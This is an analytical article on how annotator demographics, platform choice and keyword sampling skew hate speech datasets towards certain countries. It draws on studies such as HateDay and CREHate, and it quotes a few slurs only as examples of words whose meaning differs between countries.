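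i-D's *How one teen’s TikTok created a crisis for the paid survey industry* reports that women made up 75% of the people taking surveys on Prolific at the peak of the surge caused by the video. One researcher found that 91% of her respondents were women. The surge disrupted about 4,600 studies, around a third of those active at the time. Prolific said that most of the data from these studies was salvageable. It refunded the worst-affected researchers and introduced new tools for balancing samples.

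A team that collected toxicity labels in early July and again in August could therefore have reached very different groups of people, even with the same platform, country filter and instructions. If the labels changed, the team might have attributed the change to the posts or the guidelines. For this reason, a dataset's documentation should give the annotation dates as well as the platform's name.

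### Who labelled five toxicity datasets

Platform surveys describe the people who could have labelled a dataset, but readers depend on its creators' records to learn who did. The table compares five English datasets: those of Thomas Davidson and colleagues (2017) and Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues (2018), the Social Bias Inference Corpus of Maarten Sap and colleagues (2020), the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of Chris Kennedy and colleagues (2020), and HateXplain by Binny Mathew and colleagues (2021).

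| Dataset | Platform | Where the annotators lived |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | CrowdFlower | Not reported |
| Founta and colleagues | CrowdFlower | 48% in Venezuela |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Mechanical Turk | United States and Canada |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Mechanical Turk | United States |
| HateXplain | Mechanical Turk | Not reported |

Founta and colleagues had annotators sort about 80,000 English tweets into abusive, hateful, spam and normal. Venezuela accounted for 48% of the annotators but only 18.5% of CrowdFlower's traffic in late 2016. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts workers on a task and the other counts visits to a website. Venezuela's deep economic crisis may help explain its large share of annotators, since a few cents in dollars were worth more there than in most other countries.

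If five people drawn at random from this crowd label each tweet, about 96% of tweets will have at least one Venezuelan annotator, and 46% will have a Venezuelan majority. Most of these annotators presumably spoke Spanish as their first language. They should judge an English death threat as well as anyone, but slurs and irony are harder to judge in a foreign language. For example, *negro* is the ordinary Spanish word for "black" but is dated and often offensive in English.

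Worker surveys record people's age, income and country, but not whether they find a given post hateful. They can show that Venezuelans labelled many of the tweets, but not that Americans would have labelled them differently, so none of this evidence proves that the labels are wrong.

Sap and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States and Canada to annotate the Social Bias Inference Corpus. If the two countries' shares of workers were still those that Difallah and colleagues measured, only about one in 70 of these annotators was in Canada. Of the annotators, 82% were white and 4% were Black. Each post had three annotators, so if workers picked up posts at random, about 88% of posts would have had no Black annotator.

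Measuring Hate Speech hired 11,143 workers based in the United States and asked for their race, religion, politics, education and income, among other things. Researchers can use these records to compare groups within the United States, but not to compare countries.

Readers can't determine the annotators' countries from the other two datasets. The file that Davidson and colleagues released lists how many people voted for each label but not where they lived, although CrowdFlower supplied that information with its results. HateXplain includes an anonymous number for each annotator, so readers can count how many posts each person labelled but can't identify their country.

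### Why a platform's shares don't carry over to its labels

Survey figures can't reliably fill such gaps, because the workers on a particular task can differ greatly from the workers on the platform. Even if 75% of the platform's workers are American, for instance, it doesn't follow that 75% of HateXplain's labels came from Americans.

When a batch of tasks is finished within an hour or two, the time of posting alone can change the mix of countries its workers come from. In the survey by Difallah and colleagues, the American share of workers was about 45% at 10:00 UTC, when it is afternoon in India and night or early morning in the United States. It was about 90% at midnight UTC, which is evening for most Americans. If three workers chosen at random label a post, the chance that all three are American is about 9% at 10:00 UTC and 73% at midnight.

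Pay matters too, because the same amount is worth more in some countries than in others. Posch and colleagues paid every participant ten cents, and CrowdFlower asked participants to rate this against the pay for other tasks, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The average rating was 4.1 in Mexico and India but as low as 3.3 in Germany. A task open to all three countries at that rate of pay would probably attract relatively few Germans.

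Quality checks remove workers from some countries more often than from others. Posch and colleagues collected 1,800 responses from each country, but kept 1,497 from the United States and only 877 from Indonesia. They suggest that people with weaker English may have found the questions more tiring and been more tempted to answer at random. Filters based on a worker's record can have a similar effect before the task begins. HateXplain required a 95% approval rate and at least 5,000 approved tasks, which excluded casual workers from every country but may have excluded more from some countries than from others.

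A few people often do most of the work. In 2010, workers on Mechanical Turk typically completed 20 to 100 tasks a week, but Ipeirotis found a few who completed thousands and earned over $1,000 a month. The curve that Difallah and colleagues fitted implies that the most active tenth of workers would give a little over half of all responses, even though each worker could answer the survey only once a month. Work could be even more concentrated in labelling tasks without such a limit.

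Suppose 70 Americans and 30 Indians work on a dataset. If each American labels 20 posts and each Indian labels 100, Indians are 30% of the annotators but supply 3,000 of the 4,400 labels, or 68%. A paper that reported only the annotators' countries would mislead readers about whose judgements the dataset contains. The 48% in Founta and colleagues' dataset is also a share of people, and those people's share of the labels could be much larger or smaller.

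Researchers can prevent this by limiting how many posts one person may label. The released version of Measuring Hate Speech contains 135,556 sets of ratings from 7,912 people, an average of about 17 each. A limit slows recruitment and requires more workers, which is a serious obstacle in countries where a platform has few. With 20,000 posts, three labels per post and a limit of 100 posts per person, a researcher needs at least 600 annotators. That is feasible for the United States but six times the number of Chinese speakers in *Pushback in a Haystack*.

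## How the choice of posts favours a few countries

Even researchers who recruit annotators from several countries seldom choose posts by country. They choose a website and a list of search terms, which largely determine whose posts end up in the dataset.

### The site and the search terms

Twitter, which became X in 2023, is the most common source of posts for hate speech datasets, and its users are concentrated in a few countries. In *A Python Library for Exploratory Data Analysis on Twitter Data* (2020), 36% of the 2019 tweets that carried a location came from the United States, 7% from Saudi Arabia and 6% from Great Britain. The top ten included no country in South Asia and only one in Africa, Egypt. These figures are rough, because the developers searched for tweets language by language and few people attach a location to what they post. But a dataset from such a site will contain many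 posts by Americans and few by Nigerians, even if researchers pick the posts at random.

Search terms can then make the imbalance much larger. Suppose people in country A write 60% of a site's posts and people in country B write 10%. A team in country A searches for slurs that are common there. The list matches 2% of A's posts but only 0.5% of B's, because people in B mostly use other slurs. For every million posts on the site, the numbers are:

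| | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 600,000 | 100,000 | 6 to 1 |
| Posts that match A's slurs | 12,000 | 500 | 24 to 1 |
| Posts that match if B has its own list, also at 2% | 12,000 | 2,000 | 6 to 1 |

The search turns a ratio of 6 to 1 into 24 to 1, although people in A and B may be equally hateful. A separate list for B would undo the effect of the search, but the site's 6 to 1 ratio would remain. To get equal numbers, the team would also have to keep a larger share of B's matches than of A's.

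The 500 posts from B are also a poor sample of B's hate speech. They are in the dataset because they contain A's slurs, so many of their authors probably write like people in A. A model could classify all 500 correctly and still miss most of the hate speech in B.

### What early keyword searches collected

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed that search terms had strongly shaped the datasets then in use. None of the six they examined was a purely random sample. The share of abusive posts in these datasets ranged from 9.6% to 58.1%, while Founta and colleagues had estimated that only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive.

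The most popular of the six was a set of about 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016, with labels for racism and sexism. They had searched Twitter for 17 terms, including "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose contestants attracted sexist tweets. Models trained on this dataset therefore got some of their examples of sexism from tweets about Australian television.

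A few accounts had also written most of the abuse. According to Wiegand and colleagues, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A country breakdown of the racist tweets would therefore have shown little more than where one person lived.

Many of the sexist tweets were complaints about women commenting on football, so "football" and "commentator" were among the words that best predicted abuse. When Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport, it flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. In another dataset, drawn from Facebook pages on contentious topics, common Arabic names such as Azan and Nahid were associated with abuse. A classifier that learned this association would wrongly flag more posts wherever such names are common.

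The Waseem and Hovy classifier scored 80.5 out of 100 on held-out tweets from its own dataset, but between 53 and 62 on the other five datasets. (The score, F1, combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are abusive, with recall, the share of abusive posts that are flagged.) The classifier relied on individual words. Modern language models make better use of context, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but even a better model can't learn from posts that the search never found.

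Wiegand and colleagues compared datasets from different sites, so they could not separate the effect of the search terms from that of the site. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) drew both random and topic-based samples of 20,000 posts from the same two collections. On comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, their classifier's F1 score for abusive posts was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with topic-based ones. On comments from the Civil Comments platform, the scores were 33.7 and 28.9. Searching by topic made abuse harder to detect in both collections, but changing the source made a bigger difference. A dataset built with better search terms may therefore still reflect the peculiarities of its site.

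Searches for slurs and swear words also bring in plenty of casual swearing. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) reports that in three datasets, text search raised the share of offensive posts but lowered the share of those posts that were abusive. Annotators then spend much of their time on posts that contain rude words but attack no one. A country's norms about swearing probably affect the labels on these posts more than the labels on death threats.

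### An audit of 75 datasets

In a 2024 audit, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far hate speech datasets favour certain languages and countries. They found 143 candidate datasets in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, and kept the 75 that had documentation, focused on hate speech and were still obtainable. Of these, 44 consisted only of tweets, and another four combined tweets with posts from other sites.

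English accounted for all of these datasets in 2016 but only 39% by 2023. Arabic came second, with 12 datasets to English's 29. This is progress for speakers of other languages, but the figures don't show whether the English datasets include posts from Nigeria as well as the United States.

Public datasets rarely include locations, so to locate each tweet's author, the researchers needed the tweet's ID number to look it up on Twitter. They obtained IDs for nine of the 15 English datasets that used tweets. If a tweet had a geotag, meaning coordinates from the author's device, they assigned the author to that country. Otherwise they took the location typed into the author's profile and ran it through Google's geocoding service, which matches place names to countries. They checked 50 of these English matches by hand, and 92% were correct. The service failed on some entries that a person would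 understand, such as flag emojis and "Down Under".

The team then compared the authors' countries with three reference populations:

| Reference population | How the team estimated it | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users who write in the language | All tweets from one day in September 2022 | Whether the datasets match the site |
| Social media users who speak the language | Facebook and Instagram audience figures for advertisers | Whether they match social media more broadly |
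| Everyone who speaks the language | Published counts of speakers | Whether they match the people a tool might affect |

Most authors in the English datasets lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. These two countries, along with Australia and Canada, were overrepresented compared with social media users and with English speakers in general. India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented. The Spanish datasets had too many authors from Chile and Spain and too few from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. Authors from Jordan dominated the Arabic datasets, while those from Egypt, Algeria and Iraq were underrepresented.

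The Arabic and Spanish imbalances were largely deliberate, because two teams set out to study a particular country and said so. One collected 403,688 tweets from people in Jordan's main cities, 84% of all the Arabic posts in the audit. The other searched for Chilean slang. However, anyone who pools the Arabic datasets without checking where the posts come from will train a model mostly on posts from Jordan.

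Country shares in the English datasets followed Twitter's much more closely, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic. (A correlation of 1 means the two sets of shares rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) This might suggest that the site explains the whole imbalance and that search terms hardly matter.

But search terms can have a large effect even when the correlation is high. If the earlier example of countries A and B included six more countries that each wrote 5% of the posts and matched A's slurs as rarely as B does, the search would raise A's share from 60% to 86% and lower B's from 10% to less than 4%. The correlation between the shares before and after would still be 0.998, because A is far ahead of the rest both times. Tonneau and colleagues found large gaps between the English datasets and Twitter's population,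 and they think sampling choices contributed. Almost none of the teams behind the English datasets mentioned focusing on a country, so these choices were probably unintentional.

### How far to trust the audit

The team could assign a country to about 50,000 English tweets, only 8% of the posts in the English datasets. The nine datasets with usable IDs did not include two of the best-known collections, by Davidson and colleagues and by Founta and colleagues. Of the five datasets compared in the previous section, only HateXplain had usable IDs.

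The missing authors may also differ from those the team found. For instance, people in some countries may be more willing to state their location. The team also could not look up deleted tweets, so if sites delete hateful tweets more thoroughly in some countries than in others, the surviving tweets would be unrepresentative.

The audit also covers only tweets in one language. Many people in India and Nigeria mix English with local languages, and some researchers have built datasets of such posts. Including them would probably reduce the shortage of Indian and Nigerian authors, but it would not help a model trained only on English posts. The audit could not test whether Reddit and other sites have the same imbalance.

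These gaps make the exact degree of over- or underrepresentation uncertain, but they are unlikely to reverse the main result, because American dominance of the English datasets is large and fits what is known about Twitter. Whether that dominance is a problem depends on where people use the model. It is perhaps appropriate for a tool that moderates English tweets, because English-speaking Twitter is itself heavily American, but that reason does not apply to a tool that filters training text for a chatbot meant for worldwide use.

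### Posts from one place, annotators from another

The posts in a dataset can favour different countries from its annotators. Tonneau and colleagues checked the documentation of every dataset with real posts for where the posts and annotators came from. The documentation gave both origins, with at least some overlap between them, for 66% of Spanish datasets and 63% of Arabic ones. No English dataset's documentation gave both. Most teams behind English datasets reported only a site such as Twitter for the posts and a platform such as Mechanical Turk for the annotators, which doesn't identify the country of either.

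The Chilean team matched its annotators to the country of the posts. It collected 9,834 tweets with Chilean keywords and gave them to three Chilean annotators, whose Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.7 for every label. In another Spanish-language dataset, the annotators only partly match the posts, because three Latin Americans labelled tweets from both Latin America and Spain about immigrants.

Tonneau and colleagues suggest two reasons why English-speaking researchers pay less attention to this. Many of them live in the United States, as do many English-speaking Twitter users, so they may treat American English as the default. Arabic dialects can also differ so much that a Syrian may not understand a Moroccan's post, so researchers have to think about where their annotators come from. The problem is easier to miss in English, because an American may misread a Nigerian's post without noticing.

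In the survey described earlier, 75% of Mechanical Turk workers were American and 0.7% were British. If three workers drawn at random from this mix label each tweet, an American's tweet has a 98% chance of getting at least one American annotator, while a Briton's has a 2% chance of getting a British one. British authors are overrepresented among the posts but almost absent from the workforce, which matters for a word like "Paki". A particular task can attract a very different mix, as with the Venezuelans who labelled tweets for Founta and colleagues, but British tweets would have had few British annotators there too.

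Tonneau and colleagues recommend collecting posts from a specified country, using local search terms or the posters' locations, and hiring annotators from the same country. This is sensible advice for anyone building a tool for that country, but the resulting labels can't be used to check whether outsiders would have judged the posts differently, because all the annotators are local.

### Random samples from a full day of Twitter

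Researchers can avoid search terms if they have every post from a site. In *Just Another Day on Twitter*, Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues (2023) collected all public tweets from the 24 hours beginning on 21 September 2022, about 375 million. The audit used this collection to estimate Twitter's population. Two later studies drew random samples from it and had people label them for hate speech. These samples still reflect Twitter's users, but they don't depend on a list of slurs.

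In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and another 20,000 each for the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, whose Twitter users write mostly in English. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. For the Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian samples, all three were citizens of the country concerned. For the American sample, two were American citizens and the third was a German who had lived in the United States for more than five years.

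On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, compared with 35% in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. The annotators labelled 1.7% of Indian tweets hateful, 0.5% of American ones, 0.3% of Nigerian ones and 0.2% of Kenyan ones. The targets also varied. Religious hate, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of hate in India but did not appear in the Kenyan sample. Caste-based hate appeared only in India. In the German-language sample, two thirds of hate was political, with posts like "Greens are vermin".

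Two years later, in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of 540,000 tweets from the same day. They followed Twitter's policy at the time, which protected groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or gender but did not list political groups. Under this narrower definition, an average of 0.29% of tweets across the eight languages were hateful, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French.

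The change in definition also affected how the four countries compare. The table shows the share of hateful tweets in each study and the score of the best detection model, which the next paragraphs explain.

| | India | United States | Nigeria | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets, HateDay | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Hateful tweets, Twitter's policy | 0.56% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.20% |
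| Best model's average precision, HateDay | 42.9% | 12.3% | 30.9% | 9.1% |
| Best model's average precision, Twitter's policy | 28% | 7% | 5% | 10% |

India has the highest share of hateful tweets in both studies. The United States' share is more than twice Kenya's in the first study but slightly lower than Kenya's in the second. The second comparison rests on 52 American and 59 Kenyan tweets, so the difference could easily be chance. The drop in the American figure is more informative, because political hate was common in the American HateDay sample and the second study's definition left much of it out. A ranking of countries by hatefulness therefore depends partly on which kinds of hate the definition includes.

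### Why accuracy falls on random samples

Detection models did far worse on the random samples than on earlier tests. Both studies used average precision as the measure. To calculate it, the researchers sort the tweets by the model's score, from most to least suspicious, and go down the list. At each hateful tweet, they work out what share of the tweets so far were hateful. Average precision is the average of these shares, and a perfect model would score 100%.

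The average score across models, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test known weaknesses of detectors. It was 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. The HateDay paper concludes that the usual tests greatly overestimate how well detectors work on real social media.

Much of this drop occurs because hate is rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 4% of the others. In a dataset where 30% of posts are hateful, 90% of its flags are correct. On a site where 0.7% are hateful, only 12% of the same detector's flags are correct. Average precision also depends on how common hate is, because sorting posts at random yields a score close to the share that are hateful. That share is about 0.7% for HateDay and about 70% for HateCheck's test sentences. The low scores are the right ones for a moderator, who deals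 with real traffic, but they don't mean that the models are nine times worse at classifying real tweets than test sentences.

The same arithmetic complicates comparisons between countries. Perspective was the best model in both India and the United States, with average precision of 42.9% on Indian tweets and 12.3% on American ones. But hate was more than three times as common in the Indian sample, and in both countries the score was about 25 times what random sorting would achieve. Dividing by the random score is a crude correction, but it removes most of the apparent Indian advantage.

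Another explanation from the HateDay team is that existing datasets cover India's typical targets better. For each language and country, the team compared the groups that existing datasets focus on with the groups that people attacked in HateDay. The closer the match, the better the models did, with a correlation of 0.76. The number of labelled posts available had no significant correlation with performance. English, for example, has the most labelled posts but scored only 10.1%, compared with 37.7% for French. This suggests that collecting more posts with the same search terms would achieve little. But the 0.76 correlation is based on only 12 languages and countries, and part of it may again reflect how common hate was in each.

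A model trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9% on HateDay's Nigerian sample, compared with 8.6% for Perspective, but this advantage may have come more from a shared definition of hate than from local knowledge. HateDay notes that its guidelines borrowed from the ones behind that model, which may have favoured it. When Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues tested the same model under Twitter's policy, Perspective scored higher, with just 5%.

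The 2026 study also tested GPT-5.1, a larger OpenAI language model that newer ones have since overtaken, without giving it any training examples. It caught most of the hate but also flagged many harmless tweets. The conventional models were more useful for ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% they ranked highest, so human moderators could find a lot of hate by starting at the top.

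Random sampling is also expensive. At the American rate of 0.17%, researchers would need about 577,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. With three labels per tweet and 15 seconds per label, the work would take around 7,200 hours and cost about £43,000 before fees at Prolific's 2025 minimum rate. This helps explain why researchers keep using search terms to collect training data, even though random samples are better for testing.

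Neither study can show how much of the difference between countries comes from the annotators. Three Indians labelled the Indian tweets and three other people labelled the American ones. If the Indian annotators were stricter, that alone would make India's share of hateful tweets look higher.

### Missed slurs and harmless words

When a model trained on posts from a few countries is used elsewhere, it can miss hate that uses local words or attacks local targets, and it can flag harmless local words.

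The first kind of gap comes from the search terms used to collect posts. If a slur isn't on the list, few posts containing it enter the dataset, and the model has little chance to learn it. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) introduces a method for finding such gaps. The method found *maadarchod*, a Hindi equivalent of "motherfucker" that was missing from the toxicity model's training data, and *presstitute*, a blend of "press" and "prostitute" that is disproportionately common in Indian social media. Developers can add such words to the list once they know about them.

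Hate against unfamiliar targets is harder for a model to learn to recognise. Tonneau and colleagues give the example of the Fulani, an ethnic group who are an important target of online hate in Nigeria but not in Britain or the United States. Because most posts that mention the Fulani are presumably harmless, a model has to learn, beyond the name, which accusations and stereotypes people use against them, and this requires examples from Nigeria.

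The second kind of mistake happens when a model applies one country's meaning of a word to another country's posts. The Spanish verb *fregar* can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador, so a model trained mainly on tweets from Spain might flag harmless Ecuadorian ones. In underrepresented countries, a model can therefore miss real abuse and also flag ordinary conversation.

The choice of training posts could also easily lead a model to mislabel the cricket post from the first section. If most training posts with the word "Paki" come from Britain and are hateful, a model will learn to treat the word as a sign of hate. Adding posts from Pakistan would help only if the annotators recognised the neutral meaning. A British panel might label those posts toxic too, which would reinforce the model's mistake.

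These examples show how the mistakes arise, but not how common they are. Among the 50 tweets that the best model ranked highest in each HateDay sample, 32.3% were offensive but not hateful. Other frequent false alarms were tweets that quoted someone else's hate or made little sense without the surrounding conversation. HateDay did not count mistakes caused by local vocabulary separately, so ordinary swearing may cause more false alarms than words like *fregar*.

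## One set of English posts labelled in five countries

In HateDay, differences between countries could come from either the tweets or the annotators. The CREHate dataset removes that ambiguity because people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States all labelled the same 1,580 English posts. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, found that all five countries' majority labels matched on only 56.2% of the posts, and they attribute much of the disagreement to culture. The evidence for this is better for some countries than for others, because the team hired annotators through three different platforms.

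### Choosing the posts

The team took 980 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), whose original annotators lived in the United States and Canada. About two thirds of these posts were originally labelled hateful, and the team balanced them across targets such as race, gender and religion. The posts came from Reddit, Twitter and two sites popular with the far right, Gab and Stormfront.

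Because SBIC leans towards American topics, the team added 150 posts from each of the other four countries. It asked residents of each country which groups people there commonly attack and which words the attackers use, and collected at least 20 keywords per country. The team then searched local Reddit forums and comments on local news channels' YouTube videos. The British posts include words such as "gypsy" and "paki", and the South African ones include "boer".

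The team drew 300 comments from each country's results and had two local people label each one. It kept 50 that both called hateful, 50 that neither did and 50 that only one did, so a third of the local posts are in the dataset because two people from the same country disagreed about them.

CREHate was built to contain difficult posts, so it is useful for studying disagreement, but its 56.2% figure is a poor guide to how common disagreement is on ordinary social media. In HateDay's random samples, fewer than 1% of tweets were hateful on average, and panels from any five countries would presumably agree that most of the rest were harmless.

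### Hiring the annotators

Annotators had to be citizens and residents of the country they represented and to have spent most of their lives there, so emigrants could not stand in for people who had stayed. The team chose platforms based on where it could find enough people, using Prolific for three countries, Mechanical Turk for the United States and the platform Tictag for Singapore.

| | Australia | Britain | South Africa | United States | Singapore |
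|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Prolific | Prolific | Prolific | Mechanical Turk | Tictag |
| Annotators | 216 | 405 | 173 | 166 | 103 |
| Average labels per person | 37 | 20 | 46 | 48 | 77 |
| Aged 20 to 29 | 52% | 28% | 73% | 3% | 60% |
| Largest racial group | White, 68% | White, 89% | Black, 77% | White, 87% | Asian, 100% |
| Liberal or moderately liberal | 70% | 59% | 41% | 63% | 36% |
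| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.408 | 0.425 | 0.351 | 0.462 | 0.344 |

(The paper gives a total of 1,061 annotators, but its figures for the five countries add up to 1,063. The average number of labels per person follows from the five labels that each country supplied for each post.)

Annotators earned £0.90 or $1.12 for each batch of 15 posts, labelling each post "hate", "non-hate" or "I don't know". Four of the questions checked their attention. Two of these included the answer to pick, and the other two used posts that everyone so far, in every country, had labelled the same way. Such posts are unlikely to exclude an attentive worker for having different national norms. The team collected five definite labels per post from each country and used the majority label.

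The instructions defined hate speech as offensive language that targets people for inherent characteristics such as race or religion. They also told annotators to label from their own cultural perspective and to imagine how people of their nationality would think. The labels are therefore partly guesses about what others in the annotator's country would think. This may have exaggerated differences between countries, if annotators relied on stereotypes of their own nation, and hidden personal opinions that differ from the national norm.

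### How often the countries agreed

All five countries gave the same label to 888 posts, or 56.2% of the set. They all labelled 365 of these hateful, according to *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), a study of language models that reuses the data, which leaves about 523 that they all labelled not hateful. One country disagreed with the other four on 25.5% of posts, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 18.3%.

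Unanimity is a strict standard, since one dissenting country is enough to break it. Country label agreement, the share of posts on which two countries' majority labels coincide, gives a milder picture. Five countries form ten pairs. All ten agree on a unanimous post, six agree when the split is four to one, and four agree when it is three to two. The average agreement is therefore

0.562 × 1 + 0.255 × 0.6 + 0.183 × 0.4 = 0.788

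so a typical pair of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts. The table lists each pair with an index of cultural distance, which is explained below.

| Pair | Country label agreement | Cultural distance | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | 84% | 0.14 | Same |
| Britain and United States | 82% | 0.45 | Different |
| Australia and United States | 81% | 0.02 | Different |
| South Africa and United States | 80% | 0.34 | Different |
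| Australia and South Africa | 78% | 0.34 | Same |
| Britain and South Africa | 78% | 0.46 | Same |
| Australia and Singapore | 77% | 3.84 | Different |
| Britain and Singapore | 77% | 3.48 | Different |
| Singapore and United States | 77% | 3.65 | Different |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74% | 2.18 | Different |

To one more decimal place, agreement ranged from 83.7% for Australia and Britain to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa.

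Two countries can disagree because one is stricter or because each objects to different posts. McNemar's test, which the team ran on every pair, detects only differences in strictness. If countries A and B disagree on 300 posts, and A labels 200 of them as hate while B labels the other 100, the result will be significant. If each labels 150 as hate, it won't be, although they disagree just as often. Eight of the ten pairs differed significantly, so differences in strictness were common.

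Average agreement was 80.5% on the SBIC posts and 76.2% on the locally collected ones, but the gap widens after correcting for chance. Judging from the paper's other scores, countries labelled about 50% of SBIC posts hateful but only 37% of local posts, so chance agreement is more likely on the local ones. With the correction used in Krippendorff's alpha, agreement was about 0.61 on SBIC posts and 0.49 on local ones.

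Some of that gap must come from the decision to include posts on which local people had disagreed. Agreement was lowest on the Australian posts, at 72.9%, and highest among the local sets on the South African ones, at 78.5%. The posts from the countries that differed most therefore did not produce the most disagreement.

### What they disagreed about

Local knowledge can affect how people label a post. One joke compares people in Harlem, a historically Black part of New York, to monkeys without mentioning race. Every panel except South Africa's labelled it hateful, perhaps because some South Africans didn't know Harlem. Another post calls the EFF, a South African political party, a terrorist organisation. Only the South African panel labelled it hateful.

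Local annotators are sometimes more lenient than foreign ones. The Australian, British and South African panels labelled a comment about Malays in Singapore being "holier than thou" as hateful, but the Singaporean and American panels did not. Most Malays are Muslim, but only 5% of the Singaporean annotators were. If the team assigned posts at random, about three quarters of the posts would have had no Muslim annotator from Singapore. The Singaporean label for this comment may therefore reflect the views of non-Malays.

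Two of the researchers classified 400 of the 692 disputed posts by reason for disagreement, using a list that Marta Sandri and colleagues published in 2023. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by personal bias, swearing and missing information. Personal bias and missing information were more common in the local posts, many of which were comments on political news. The SBIC posts had more swearing and wordplay.

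These categories are educated guesses, because the researchers read the posts but did not ask annotators for their reasons. They assigned "personal bias" to posts on divisive topics because annotators' opinions were likely to matter there. At first the researchers agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected score of 0.56, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. They also didn't classify the posts on which all countries agreed. Sarcasm, for example, may be just as common in those posts, in which case it might not explain why the countries disagreed on the others.

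People within one country can also disagree about sarcasm and swearing, so this analysis can't establish that the disagreement is cultural. The team's argument that it is cultural depends on two statistical comparisons.

### Agreement and cultural distance

The team compared agreement against an index of cultural distance that Bruce Kogut and Harbir Singh introduced in 1988. The index uses national scores on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. For each dimension, it takes the squared difference between two countries' scores and divides it by how much countries generally vary on that dimension. The distance is the average of these results, and it is 0 when two countries have identical scores.

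Countries that were further apart on the index agreed less, with a correlation of −0.658 (p = 0.039). However, the four pairs that include Singapore are between 2.18 and 3.84 apart, while no other pair is more than 0.46 apart. The correlation therefore mostly reflects whether a pair includes Singapore, and using only that fact in place of the distances gives a stronger correlation of about −0.75. Among Singapore's four pairs the relationship is reversed, because South Africa is the closest to Singapore on the index but agreed with it least.

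The p-value is also too low because it is calculated as if the ten pairs were independent. Each country appears in four of them, so one unusual country affects 40% of the data. A fairer test shuffles the five cultural profiles among the countries and counts how often the correlation is at least this strongly negative. With the table's rounded figures, this happens in 22 of the 120 possible arrangements, or about 18%. Cultural distance may well matter, but five countries are too few to show it.

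### Comparison with random groups

The other comparison tests whether countries disagree more than any two small groups would. Two panels of five people will sometimes reach different majorities even if they come from the same town, because their members differ.

Each post had 25 labels, five from each country. The team ignored the countries, drew two random groups of five labels for each post and took each group's majority. It then calculated the share of all 1,580 posts on which the two groups matched, and repeated the whole procedure 100,000 times. On average, the random groups agreed on 81% of posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. (The standard deviation measures how much the result typically varied from one repetition to the next.)

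Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0%, so their distance from the random average is

(0.740 − 0.81) ÷ 0.008 = −8.75

standard deviations. Lee and colleagues report 8.44, presumably because they used unrounded figures. Chance would practically never produce a gap this large. Australia and Britain were 3.22 standard deviations above the random average, which means that their panels matched better than mixed groups did.

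The paper puts the average pair of countries 2.58 standard deviations below random groups in one passage and 2.62 in another. The pairwise results fit 2.62 better, and the difference does not affect the conclusion. Both figures probably understate how unusual the result is, because the standard deviation is for a single pair of random groups, and an average over ten pairs would vary less.

The effect is statistically significant but not large. Two randomly mixed groups disagreed on about 300 of the 1,580 posts, while the average pair of countries disagreed on about 335. Singapore and South Africa disagreed on 411. So most of the disagreement between any two countries could be expected even between randomly mixed groups.

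These random groups are an imperfect baseline because they mix people from several countries, so any differences between countries also cause disagreement between the groups. Two panels from the same country would be a better baseline, but CREHate has only one panel per country for each post.

The test rules out small panels as the only cause of the differences, but it can't show which shared characteristic of a panel's members caused them. If all 1,063 annotators had been Australians hired on three platforms, and people on one platform had been more careless or more lenient, grouping them by platform would also have produced agreement well below that of random groups.

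One weakness of the simulation is that it redraws the labels separately for every post, which scatters a strict annotator's labels across both groups. In the real data, all of that person's labels count towards one country. Singapore had only 103 annotators, who supplied 77 labels each on average, so a few unusual people could have shifted its labels on many posts. Shuffling annotators among the countries, with each person's labels kept together, would account for this. Researchers may be able to run that test, because Hugging Face's *CREHate* page includes a file of the raw annotations.

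### Platform or country

Platforms can probably affect labels. Qarout, Checco and colleagues, in *Platform-Related Factors in Repeatability and Reproducibility of Crowdsourcing Tasks*, repeated the same experiments over time and on different platforms. Data quality was stable over time on each platform but differed significantly between platforms.

CREHate may show such an effect. Americans chose "I don't know" for 2.7% of posts, compared with about 6% to 7% in the other four countries. The American annotators were all "Masters", a group of highly experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, and Lee and colleagues suggest that such workers may have avoided the option. If so, the difference has more to do with Mechanical Turk than with American culture.

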